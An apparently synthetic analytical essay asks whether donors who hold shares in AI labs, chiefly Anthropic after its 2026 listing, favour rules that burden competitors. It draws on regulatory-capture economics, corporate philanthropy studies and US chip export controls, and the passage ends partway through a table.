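# Do donors with shares in AI labs favour rules that bind competitors over rules that bind their own firm?

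## The claim and the money it concerns

AI labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have made many of their founders, employees and early investors rich. Some of these people now fund work on how governments should regulate AI, through think tanks, advocacy groups and election campaigns, and many of these donors still own shares in their lab. Critics worry that owning shares will lead them to support rules that burden their lab's competitors and neglect rules that would burden the lab itself.

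Suppose a donor owns shares in a US AI lab while Congress considers two bills. One bans the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The lab sells no chips, and the ban may slow its Chinese competitors, so the shares probably lose nothing and may gain. The other bill makes AI developers pay for serious harm that their models cause. The lab would then face lawsuits, insurance premiums and perhaps delayed releases, so the shares may well fall. A donor with no stake could compare the bills purely on how much danger each removes. The shareholder can do that too, but also has a financial reason to prefer the chip ban.

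A lab-equity donor is anyone who gives money made from shares in an AI lab, or gives other money while holding such shares. The group includes founders, employees, former employees and investors. The incidence of a rule is how its cost divides among the firms it affects, whichever firms the rule names. A rival-binding rule is one whose cost falls mainly on competitors of the donor's own lab. A self-binding rule costs the donor's own lab at least as much, relative to its size, as it costs competitors. The same rule can be either, depending on the donor's lab. Open-weight models, for example, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A limit on them is rival-binding for a shareholder in Anthropic, which keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, but self-binding for a shareholder in the French lab Mistral, which publishes many of its models.

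### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

1. The donor's wealth depends on the fortunes of one lab.
2. Rules on AI differ in incidence, so that some of them cost that lab much less than they cost its competitors.
3. Donors respond to this difference, knowingly or not.
4. Their funding therefore tilts towards rival-binding rules and away from self-binding ones.

Stock filings, lockup terms and records of sales are fairly good evidence of whether a donor's wealth depends on one lab. It is harder to establish how a rule's costs fall across firms, because someone has to estimate them for each firm. Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded only since November 2026, so economists have a new kind of evidence in how the price moves when a bill advances or fails.

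In principle, researchers could measure the tilt in funding by sorting grants and donations by the rules they support, then comparing donors who hold lab shares with donors who do not. Even a clear tilt would not establish motive, and the premise about motive is the weakest part of the argument. Many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). That movement tries to do the most measurable good per dollar and has long counted AI safety among its causes. People who already believed that a careful lab at the frontier makes the world safer were more likely to join Anthropic, and they would probably fund similar policies even if their shares were worthless. To separate belief from financial interest, a researcher would want to compare the same person's giving before and after they received shares, or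 after they sold them.

People voiced this worry before the largest sums arrived. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, quotes a commenter on a forum for effective altruists who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, would get little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US arm, accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is not a neutral judge, since her group went without the money, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. These complaints are all about donors neglecting measures that would bind their own firm. The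 further claim that donors will actively favour rules that bind competitors needs its own evidence.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Most of the new money comes from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, as the press had forecast. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts both existing shares and those that staff and others can still claim. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives a lower valuation of $1.27 trillion at the first day's close, presumably because that figure leaves out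 the unclaimed shares.

Anthropic has seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the 23 November share price, each holding is worth roughly $21 billion, so a rule that moved the price by one per cent would change the value of each by about $210 million.

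All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. In March, when Anthropic's last funding round had valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months because the company became more valuable, which illustrates how much the giving depends on one firm.

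The promise is not binding. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the registration document that US companies file before a listing, that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients still open. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds among the vehicles the founders might use. For the largest sum, the claim about donors with shares in AI labs is therefore a forecast that nobody can yet check against grants, because the founders have not chosen the recipients.

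The pledge probably does little to reduce a founder's conflict of interest, though it changes the reasons for wanting a high share price. A founder who keeps the pledge will personally enjoy only a fifth of any gain in that price, but the other four fifths add to what the founder can give away. Someone who expects that money to save lives, or to make AI safer, has an unselfish reason to want the price high, and may find that reason easier to act on than greed.

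### What the staff hold

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees together hold more of its stock than the founders do. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts their combined holdings at $232 billion. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each.

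When an employee pledges shares to charity, Anthropic contributes further shares under its matching scheme. It originally gave three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of an employee's grant. By early 2025 it was offering recruits one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant, while longer-serving staff kept the old ratio. Canelakes reports that about half the workforce takes part, and cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the pledged shares are worth about $23 billion and the company's contribution a further $53 billion, an average match of 2.3 to one. If the company matches every pledged share, about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the older terms, so a fairly small group of early employees will direct much of the staff money. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the other shareholders bear the cost of the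 match.

Employees have had some chances to sell. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and Transformer heard that would-be buyers had trouble finding sellers. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of public trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Most of the rest is under a lockup, a contractual ban on selling, of up to 180 days. The founders' lockup can last up to 365 days, although part of their stock may be released about halfway through. They took nearly $2 billion out of the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), but that is less than 1.5% of what they held.

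So the first premise holds for Anthropic's founders and most of its staff until at least the spring of 2027. After that, they can choose whether to keep their shares. An employee who sells everything and buys an index fund still has money from a lab, but no longer has much reason to care which rules hurt that lab.

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright. It promised in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that none of this equity would pay for lobbying or political giving. The fund and the separate pledges by founders and employees total roughly 20% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

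Even a small fraction of such sums would matter a lot in policy work. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. One per cent of the founders' pledge would be 28 times that amount.

### Early investors and OpenAI

Two outside investors matter because they were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and had earlier invested in DeepMind, now part of Google. He has also publicly supported a pause in AI development, which does not fit the claim well.

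Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was another early Anthropic investor. He and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014. According to AsiaOne, a spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses the concern about private gain, but it is still unclear whether the couple's philanthropy grows when Anthropic does.

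OpenAI has also produced lab-equity donors. Its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, and its co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, has become a major political donor. It is less clear whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, belongs in this group, because he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

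Employees of Google DeepMind are a useful comparison because they hold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose value also depends on search advertising and other businesses. A law that hurt only AI models would cost them proportionately less than it would cost someone whose savings are all in Anthropic.

### How the money travels

US law offers donors several routes into policy, and they differ greatly in what they leave on the public record.

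| Channel | What it can do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund: a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation | Takes an irrevocable gift now and pays grants to charities later, on the donor's advice | The sponsor lists the recipients of its grants, but not which donor advised which grant |
| 501(c)(3) charity | Pays for research and education, with tight limits on lobbying and a ban on campaigning for candidates | A private foundation lists its grants and large donors; other charities may keep donors' names private |
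| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Lobbies freely and may do some election work | Its spending in outline; donors' names usually stay private unless someone volunteers them |
| Super PAC: a political committee | Raises and spends unlimited sums on elections, independently of the candidates | Donors' names and amounts |
| Gift to a candidate | Supports a campaign directly, up to a legal cap | Name, amount and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 |
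| Company lobbying | Pays staff and outside firms to press the company's case | Quarterly spending and the bills discussed, but not which side the company took |

Election money is the easiest to trace, but a donor can give to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, and the record will name only the 501(c)(4). Charitable money is much harder to trace. If an employee puts shares into a donor-advised fund, and three years later the fund makes a grant to a think tank that argues for chip export controls, the sponsor's tax return would show the grant in a long list without connecting it to the employee or to Anthropic. The grant could also come much later, because donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. Public evidence about lab-equity donors therefore covers political giving better than charitable giving, although most of the pledged money is heading for charity.

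### Why the company's position is a poor guide

Because the giving is so hard to see, observers tend to rely on a lab's own statements about a bill. Those statements are weak evidence of its shareholders' views, partly because most shareholders have little influence over them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' joint company carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Employees receive a class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters, and Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold nonvoting shares. Amazon and Google, which own nearly 15% and about 14% of the company, presumably belong to this last group, and both build their own AI models.

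A lab also takes public positions on regulation for reasons that no individual donor has. It needs customers and government contracts, and it may endorse a bill it expects to pass anyway in order to influence the details. A former employee may think her old employer reckless and donate accordingly, or she may give all the money to an unrelated cause, such as malaria nets.

The founders are a partial exception, because they run the company whose position is in question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Founders can also keep their influence after giving shares away. Sataua calculates that a founder could give up 98% of a stake and still help decide how the controlling share votes, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements that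 give Dario Amodei the votes of charities that own Anthropic stock. Anthropic's stance on a bill is therefore reasonable evidence of what its founders want from government. Using it to predict what they will fund with their own money is still a guess, and a poorer one for the thousands of other shareholders.

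## Why a firm's owners may welcome a rule that costs them something

A rule can cost a firm money and still make the firm more valuable, if it costs competitors more and some of their customers switch to the firm. Shareholders gain or lose from the rule's total effect on profit, of which compliance costs are only one part. Economists worked out most of this reasoning between 1971 and 1983, using oil refineries, railways and liquor laws as examples.

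### Why industries ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the common views that governments regulate business to protect the public and that politics is too messy to explain.

In Stigler's account, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over who can enter the market, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and legally enforced prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash. US quotas on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners preferred the quota because a subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would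 have claimed a share of it.

Stigler tested the theory on US state limits on truck weight. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want them low. He compared the limits across states with the number of trucks on farms, the average distance that railways carried freight, and the quality of the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, for which trucks were poor competitors. The three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called all three statistically significant, but in his table road quality falls well short of the usual threshold for six-wheel trucks.

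The correlation doesn't prove that railways wrote the weight limits, but their influence is clear in Texas and Louisiana. Those states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

A ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and gives the line about acquired regulation as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a weaker claim, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule may do good overall and still favour big, established firms, because they can more easily bear a large fixed cost. One example is the requirement to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. Another is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which made banks safer but also led many small banks to leave the market. Peltzman's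 claim is easier to defend, and it poses a problem for critics of donors who hold shares in AI labs, because showing that a lab would profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

Stigler also thought that politics limits what a powerful firm can get. When the government allocated the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence with legislators than in the market. A large firm that asks for a rule may therefore get a version it likes much less than the one it wanted.

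### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries protecting themselves from outsiders. The worry about lab shareholders concerns one firm and its direct competitors, and Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) is the standard theory of that case. It contrasts raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones and hopes to earn the money back later. Raising competitors' costs is safer because they cut their output quickly, so the large firm can raise its price or take market share without waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. It may also be cheap, since a compulsory product standard, for example, might shut out competitors while costing the large firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman add that firms sometimes use politics to impose costly regulation on competitors and possibly even on themselves.

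Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. A rule benefits the dominant firm if, at its existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. The rise in price depends on how much the rule adds to competitors' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and on how customers and competitors react. It follows from their set-up that

price rise = rise in competitors' marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

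where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and εₛ is the percentage by which competitors then increase their output. Suppose that the firm has half the market, that ε is 0.5 and that εₛ is 1. The price then rises by half of the increase in competitors' marginal cost. A rule that adds $2 per unit to their cost lifts the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $1 to its own average cost. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, ε is very large, the price hardly moves and the firm gains nothing.

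A simpler calculation ignores prices and counts the sales that change hands:

change in own profit = −own cost + (rivals' lost sales × share that moves to the firm × profit margin)

Suppose a safety rule costs a lab $50 million a year and also causes its rivals to lose sales. The lab gains 30% of those sales and keeps half of the extra revenue as profit.

| | Rivals lose $400m of sales | Rivals lose $100m of sales |
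|---|---|---|
| Sales that move to the lab | $120m | $30m |
| Profit on those sales | $60m | $15m |
| Lab's own cost | $50m | $50m |
| Change in the lab's profit | +$10m | −$35m |

The lab breaks even when its rivals lose about $333 million. It pays $50 million in both columns, so anyone who looked only at that cost would call the rule a burden in both cases. They might then conclude that a shareholder who supported the rule had put safety before money, even though the shareholder would have profited in the first case.

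These figures are invented, and in a real case the share of sales that moves to the lab is probably the hardest to estimate. When a rule takes a product off the market, its customers may go to the lab, go to another competitor, or stop buying. There is more reason to expect a high margin. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes an industry in which training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so a lab should keep much of the revenue from each customer it wins. The paper also advises regulators to watch for strategic lobbying by the leading firms.

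The simple formula leaves out changes in the size of the market. A safety rule might reassure nervous customers and increase every firm's sales, or it might raise prices and reduce sales. Salop and Scheffman point out that a cost which falls on the whole industry can raise the industry's profits. This requires barriers that keep new firms out, customers who keep buying at higher prices, and a rule that adds more to marginal cost than to average cost. A rule that binds a firm could therefore in principle raise that firm's profits, but this is probably uncommon, since a rule that burdens all labs alike gives customers little reason to switch.

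### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that wants a rule because it hurts competitors can hardly say so in public, so it helps if somebody else wants the same rule for a better reason. Bruce Yandle named this arrangement in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency.

Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He explained this by pointing to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Regulators were also content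 with the laws because they were easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his bootleggers-and-Baptists theory "a perhaps novel but crude theory". It is crude in one way that matters for lab-equity donors, because it assigns the two motives to different people, while a donor who fears advanced AI and owns shares in a lab has both. Unlike the bootlegger, such a donor may not know exactly why they favour a rule. When belief and money favour the same rule, we can't tell from the donor's support which mattered more.

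Rules that the donor believes would reduce danger, but that would lower the value of the donor's shares, are a much better test of the donor's motives. Funding work on such a rule is fairly good evidence of sincerity. A donor who stays silent may be protecting the shares, but may also think, for example, that the bill is badly drafted or has no chance of passing.

### Companies that backed carbon limits

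The best quantitative evidence that firms behave this way comes from climate policy. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) studied a bill to cap US carbon emissions and make companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. It would have raised energy costs across the economy, yet some heavy energy users lobbied for it.

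Kennard first set out a model in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Regulation raises the two firms' unit costs by different amounts. In equilibrium a firm's profit is (α + r × g)² / 9, where α measures the size of the market, r is the strictness of the regulation, and g is the increase in the rival's unit cost from each step in strictness, minus twice the increase in the firm's own. Profit rises with r only if g is positive, so a firm gains from a stricter rule only when the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own.

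Foreign competition makes it harder for a domestic firm to gain from a rule, because foreign producers don't have to follow it and can take some of the sales that domestic firms lose. With two domestic firms and two foreign ones, a domestic firm gains only if the rule adds more than four times as much to its domestic rival's cost as to its own. If the model carries over to AI, a US lab has less to gain from a US safety rule when Chinese developers can serve the same customers without following it.

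Kennard tested the theory on 8,216 publicly traded US companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. She estimated how much the bill would cost each company's competitors from the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity or had coal reserves. Companies whose competitors faced a cost one standard deviation above the average were about 70% more likely to support the bill, relative to the overall rate of support. The amount of coal used in a company's own area made little difference, as the theory would predict if firms care mainly about their position relative to competitors.

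Kennard describes these results as purely correlational. Missing data cut the two main regressions to 2,722 and 531 companies, and company location is a rough stand-in for the cost of complying.

Two of her cases show how businesses weigh such rules. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which got nearly 70% of its smelting power from long-term hydroelectric contracts, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter was in Missouri and ran on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. The power company Xcel Energy at first misjudged its own interests. It opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then discovered that the requirement hurt competitors with older gas plants much more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 joined the campaign for a stricter one. If a utility with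 a professional staff can misjudge who will gain from a rule, a private donor probably can too, which weakens the link between a donor's true financial interest and what the donor funds.

Firms can also have more ordinary reasons for supporting a rule. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program analysed companies that opposed the repeal of fuel economy and methane rules. Besides an advantage over competitors with higher compliance costs, it mentions stable regulation and the chance for companies to market themselves as green.

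### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 Congress passed a bill giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. It required manufacturers to register, accept inspections, print larger health warnings, restrict their advertising and, in many cases, seek approval for new products. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported the bill, but R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38% of the market, opposed it.

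The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) suggests a reason for the split. If companies can barely advertise, smokers stick to brands they already know, which helps the market leader. The Associated Press reported a similar complaint in *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*, where competitors said that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share.

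The law's visible cost was small compared with the size of the market. Manufacturers had to pay the FDA's expenses, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to rise from $235 million in 2010 to $712 million in 2019. Suppose that Philip Morris paid half of the 2010 fee, in line with its market share, and earned 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. To cover its share of the fee, it would need to win about $390 million of sales from competitors, or less than 0.6% of a market worth about $70 billion. This is only a rough estimate because it leaves out the sales that every company might lose because of better warnings and less advertising.

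Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even a law ideal for public health would have benefited Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market, which the company led. They are critics of the law, and they describe several other motives for the company. In 1996 it had begun an 11-year plan to repair its reputation. They also read a 1998 company paper as a sign that it hoped federal regulation would shift some of the responsibility for the dangers of smoking, and some of the legal liability, to the government.

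Philip Morris also got concessions. The law banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but spared menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of US cigarette sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, this exemption was widely seen as a concession made in return for the company's support. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the new approval. Philip Morris was therefore supporting a specific negotiated bill, and might well have opposed a different version. Similarly, when a lab endorses an AI safety law after months of amendments, its endorsement doesn't show that it would have supported a different version.

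The leading anti-smoking groups also backed the bill, which makes this a very clear case of bootleggers and Baptists. It also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs very well. But the company had at least three good reasons to act, and we can't tell from one company's case how much the competitive reason mattered.

### From the firm to the donor

The managers of Alcoa and Philip Morris have a job to do, which is to increase profits. A lab employee who donates money has no such duty, and may never have thought about how a bill would affect the share price. Applying findings about firms to donors therefore requires further evidence, and each of the available studies provides only part of it.

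Research on corporate foundations comes closest to showing that charitable money can serve a business interest. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) uses tax forms that list every grant from the charitable arms of large US corporations. It matches these grants to the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. The data begin in 2003 and, in the later published version, run to 2016.

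- Soon after a nonprofit received a grant from a company's foundation, it became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments resembled the company's more closely than those of other nonprofits did, and the resemblance was not a matter of similar words expressing opposite opinions.
- When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

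Bertrand and colleagues conclude that companies use grants strategically to get helpful comments from nonprofits. The grants are legal but hard to trace, so agencies may take those comments as independent. A milder reading is that companies fund groups that already agree with them, and the money lets those groups say more. The timing of the comments is some evidence against this reading but doesn't rule it out. The difference matters little to the regulator, because either way the company's side sounds larger and more independent than it is.

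A second study by four of the same economists, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charity is political. That amount is 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees and 35% of what they spent on federal lobbying. The remaining giving, nearly 94%, had no political motive that the method could detect. Lab-equity donors might have a similar mix, with most of the money going to causes such as global health and a small but influential part going to policy. The comparison is loose, though, because a company controls its own foundation, whereas a lab does not choose where its employees' donations go.

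Technology founders' views on regulation are separate from what they fund. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with political donors and the general public in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). The entrepreneurs were liberal on social questions, trade and redistribution, and many supported higher taxes on people like themselves, but they were conservative on business regulation. Computer science students leaned similarly, which suggests that the attitude comes at least partly from outlook rather than from having a company to protect.

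These findings are evidence against the claim about donors with shares in AI labs in two ways. People who favour higher taxes on their own income don't consistently put their financial interests first. And a donor who dislikes regulation in general would be sceptical of rules on competitors as well as rules on their own firm. But the survey covered founders across the technology industry, years before the recent fortunes in AI, and people who joined a lab because they feared AI may have quite different views. It also couldn't show whether owning shares in a particular firm changes what someone thinks about a particular rule.

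The best evidence that owning financial assets can change how people vote is an experiment. Before the Israeli election of 2015, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. They report in *Valuing Peace* (2019) that these voters became more likely than voters who received no assets to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to the kind of person who buys shares.

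The sums were small, and no single vote could have changed the value of anyone's portfolio, so selfish calculation is a poor explanation for the result. Jha and Shayo found that owning the assets made people more aware of what conflict cost the economy and less opposed to concessions. This supports the premise that donors may respond to their holdings without knowing it. It also suggests that ownership changes which news people pay attention to, and then how they weigh the arguments.

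It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI labs. Peace would help nearly every company in the region, while a rule that binds a firm's rivals helps that firm at their expense, and nobody in the experiment faced that kind of choice. Lab employees also follow their company's fortunes closely whether or not they own shares, so owning some might not make them much more attentive. However, holdings worth millions of dollars could have effects that a small experimental portfolio would not.

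### Does promising to give the money away remove the stake?

Many Anthropic shareholders intend to donate most of the money from their shares, so they could argue that they have little to gain from a higher share price. But the value of a pledged share still rises and falls with the company's until someone sells it.

If a founder has promised to give 80% of $20 billion in shares to charity, a new law that cuts the share price by 10% costs the founder $400 million of personal wealth and the charities $1.6 billion. The charities would lose almost nothing if the founder had sold the pledged shares before the law passed and put the $16 billion into a broad index fund for them. Moving the shares into a foundation or donor-advised fund would still leave the charities exposed to the share price until the shares were sold.

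A donor can want the share price to stay high for the sake of charity without being biased. If a liability law would cost good causes $1.6 billion, an altruist can reasonably weigh that loss against the harm the law would prevent. The donor is biased if wanting a high share price affects their estimate of that harm.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains his move from a large grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. One risk he lists is that owning equity in Anthropic could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the job or see the equity lose value, but acknowledged that some risk of distortion would remain. He also noted that he already owned shares in other companies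 whose value depends on AI. Those holdings might make someone wary of an industry-wide pause, but would give little reason to favour one lab over another.

An Anthropic employee addressed the same concern in a public comment. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charities, and expected to donate most of the rest. They accepted that money set aside for donation was still a source of bias, but argued that their own shares added very little to it. Colleagues with similar values hold far more equity, which will go to similar causes, so the employee would have about 99% of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even with no shares.

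The arithmetic supports this if donors share the same values. A pledge of $5 million is less than 0.01% of the roughly $76 billion that pledged staff shares and the company's match are worth together. The assumption of shared values is the weak point, because colleagues' gifts to animal welfare do little for someone who cares only about AI safety, and donors often value their own choices more than other people's.

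If the employee is right, giving up one's shares would do little to remove the bias. The bias would also affect people who never had shares, such as the staff of a charity that expects to live on Anthropic money, or an effective altruist outside the company who hopes the money will pay for malaria nets. A study that compared donors with and without shares could then find no difference between them, even if the prospect of the money had influenced both groups.

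The employee also said they had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and had never noticed themselves thinking about their equity while doing so. They thought that colleagues, social circles and living in the San Francisco Bay Area distort people's judgement far more than shares do. Another commenter replied that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt the self-report. The experiment in Israel somewhat supports that doubt, since voters there changed their views without any direct financial reason.

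The employee's point about social influence is harder to dismiss. Even after selling every share, a donor could keep supporting rules that help Anthropic because of years spent among like-minded colleagues, as well as the beliefs that drew them there.

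## Chip export controls on China

The US government uses export controls on AI chips to slow Chinese AI developers, and the controls place very little burden on a US lab such as Anthropic. In Kennard's model of climate lobbying, foreign producers limit what a domestic firm can gain from a rule because they don't have to follow it. Chip controls instead put much of the burden on foreign developers. If owning shares in a lab affects which rules people support, the effect should be visible in support for these controls. But people who sincerely fear Chinese AI have just as much reason to support them.

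### What the rules restrict

The controls cover advanced chips, which developers need to train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. Exporters must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS issued the first rule in October 2022 and updated it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had presumed that it would refuse a licence, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their customers, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment.

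The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again in November. The earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was barred from buying if they were in a Malaysian data centre. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories abroad.

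The threshold for remote access is low. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance" per site, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can offer Chinese customers roughly 760 of them without special approval, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips or more that leading labs use to train their models.

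### How a chip shortage slows a developer

With more chips, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that supports tighter controls, argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. If AI models do more of the research, a lab with more chips should pull further ahead.

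Limits on chipmaking machines prolong the shortage by making it hard for Chinese factories to produce good chips in quantity. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close despite the controls. In a November letter to the Commerce Department, US senators cited estimates that China was six to nine months behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese researchers' talent, but also to smuggling, rented chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). In one smuggling case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

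*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the US would have than China under two possible US policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent chips through US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
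|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

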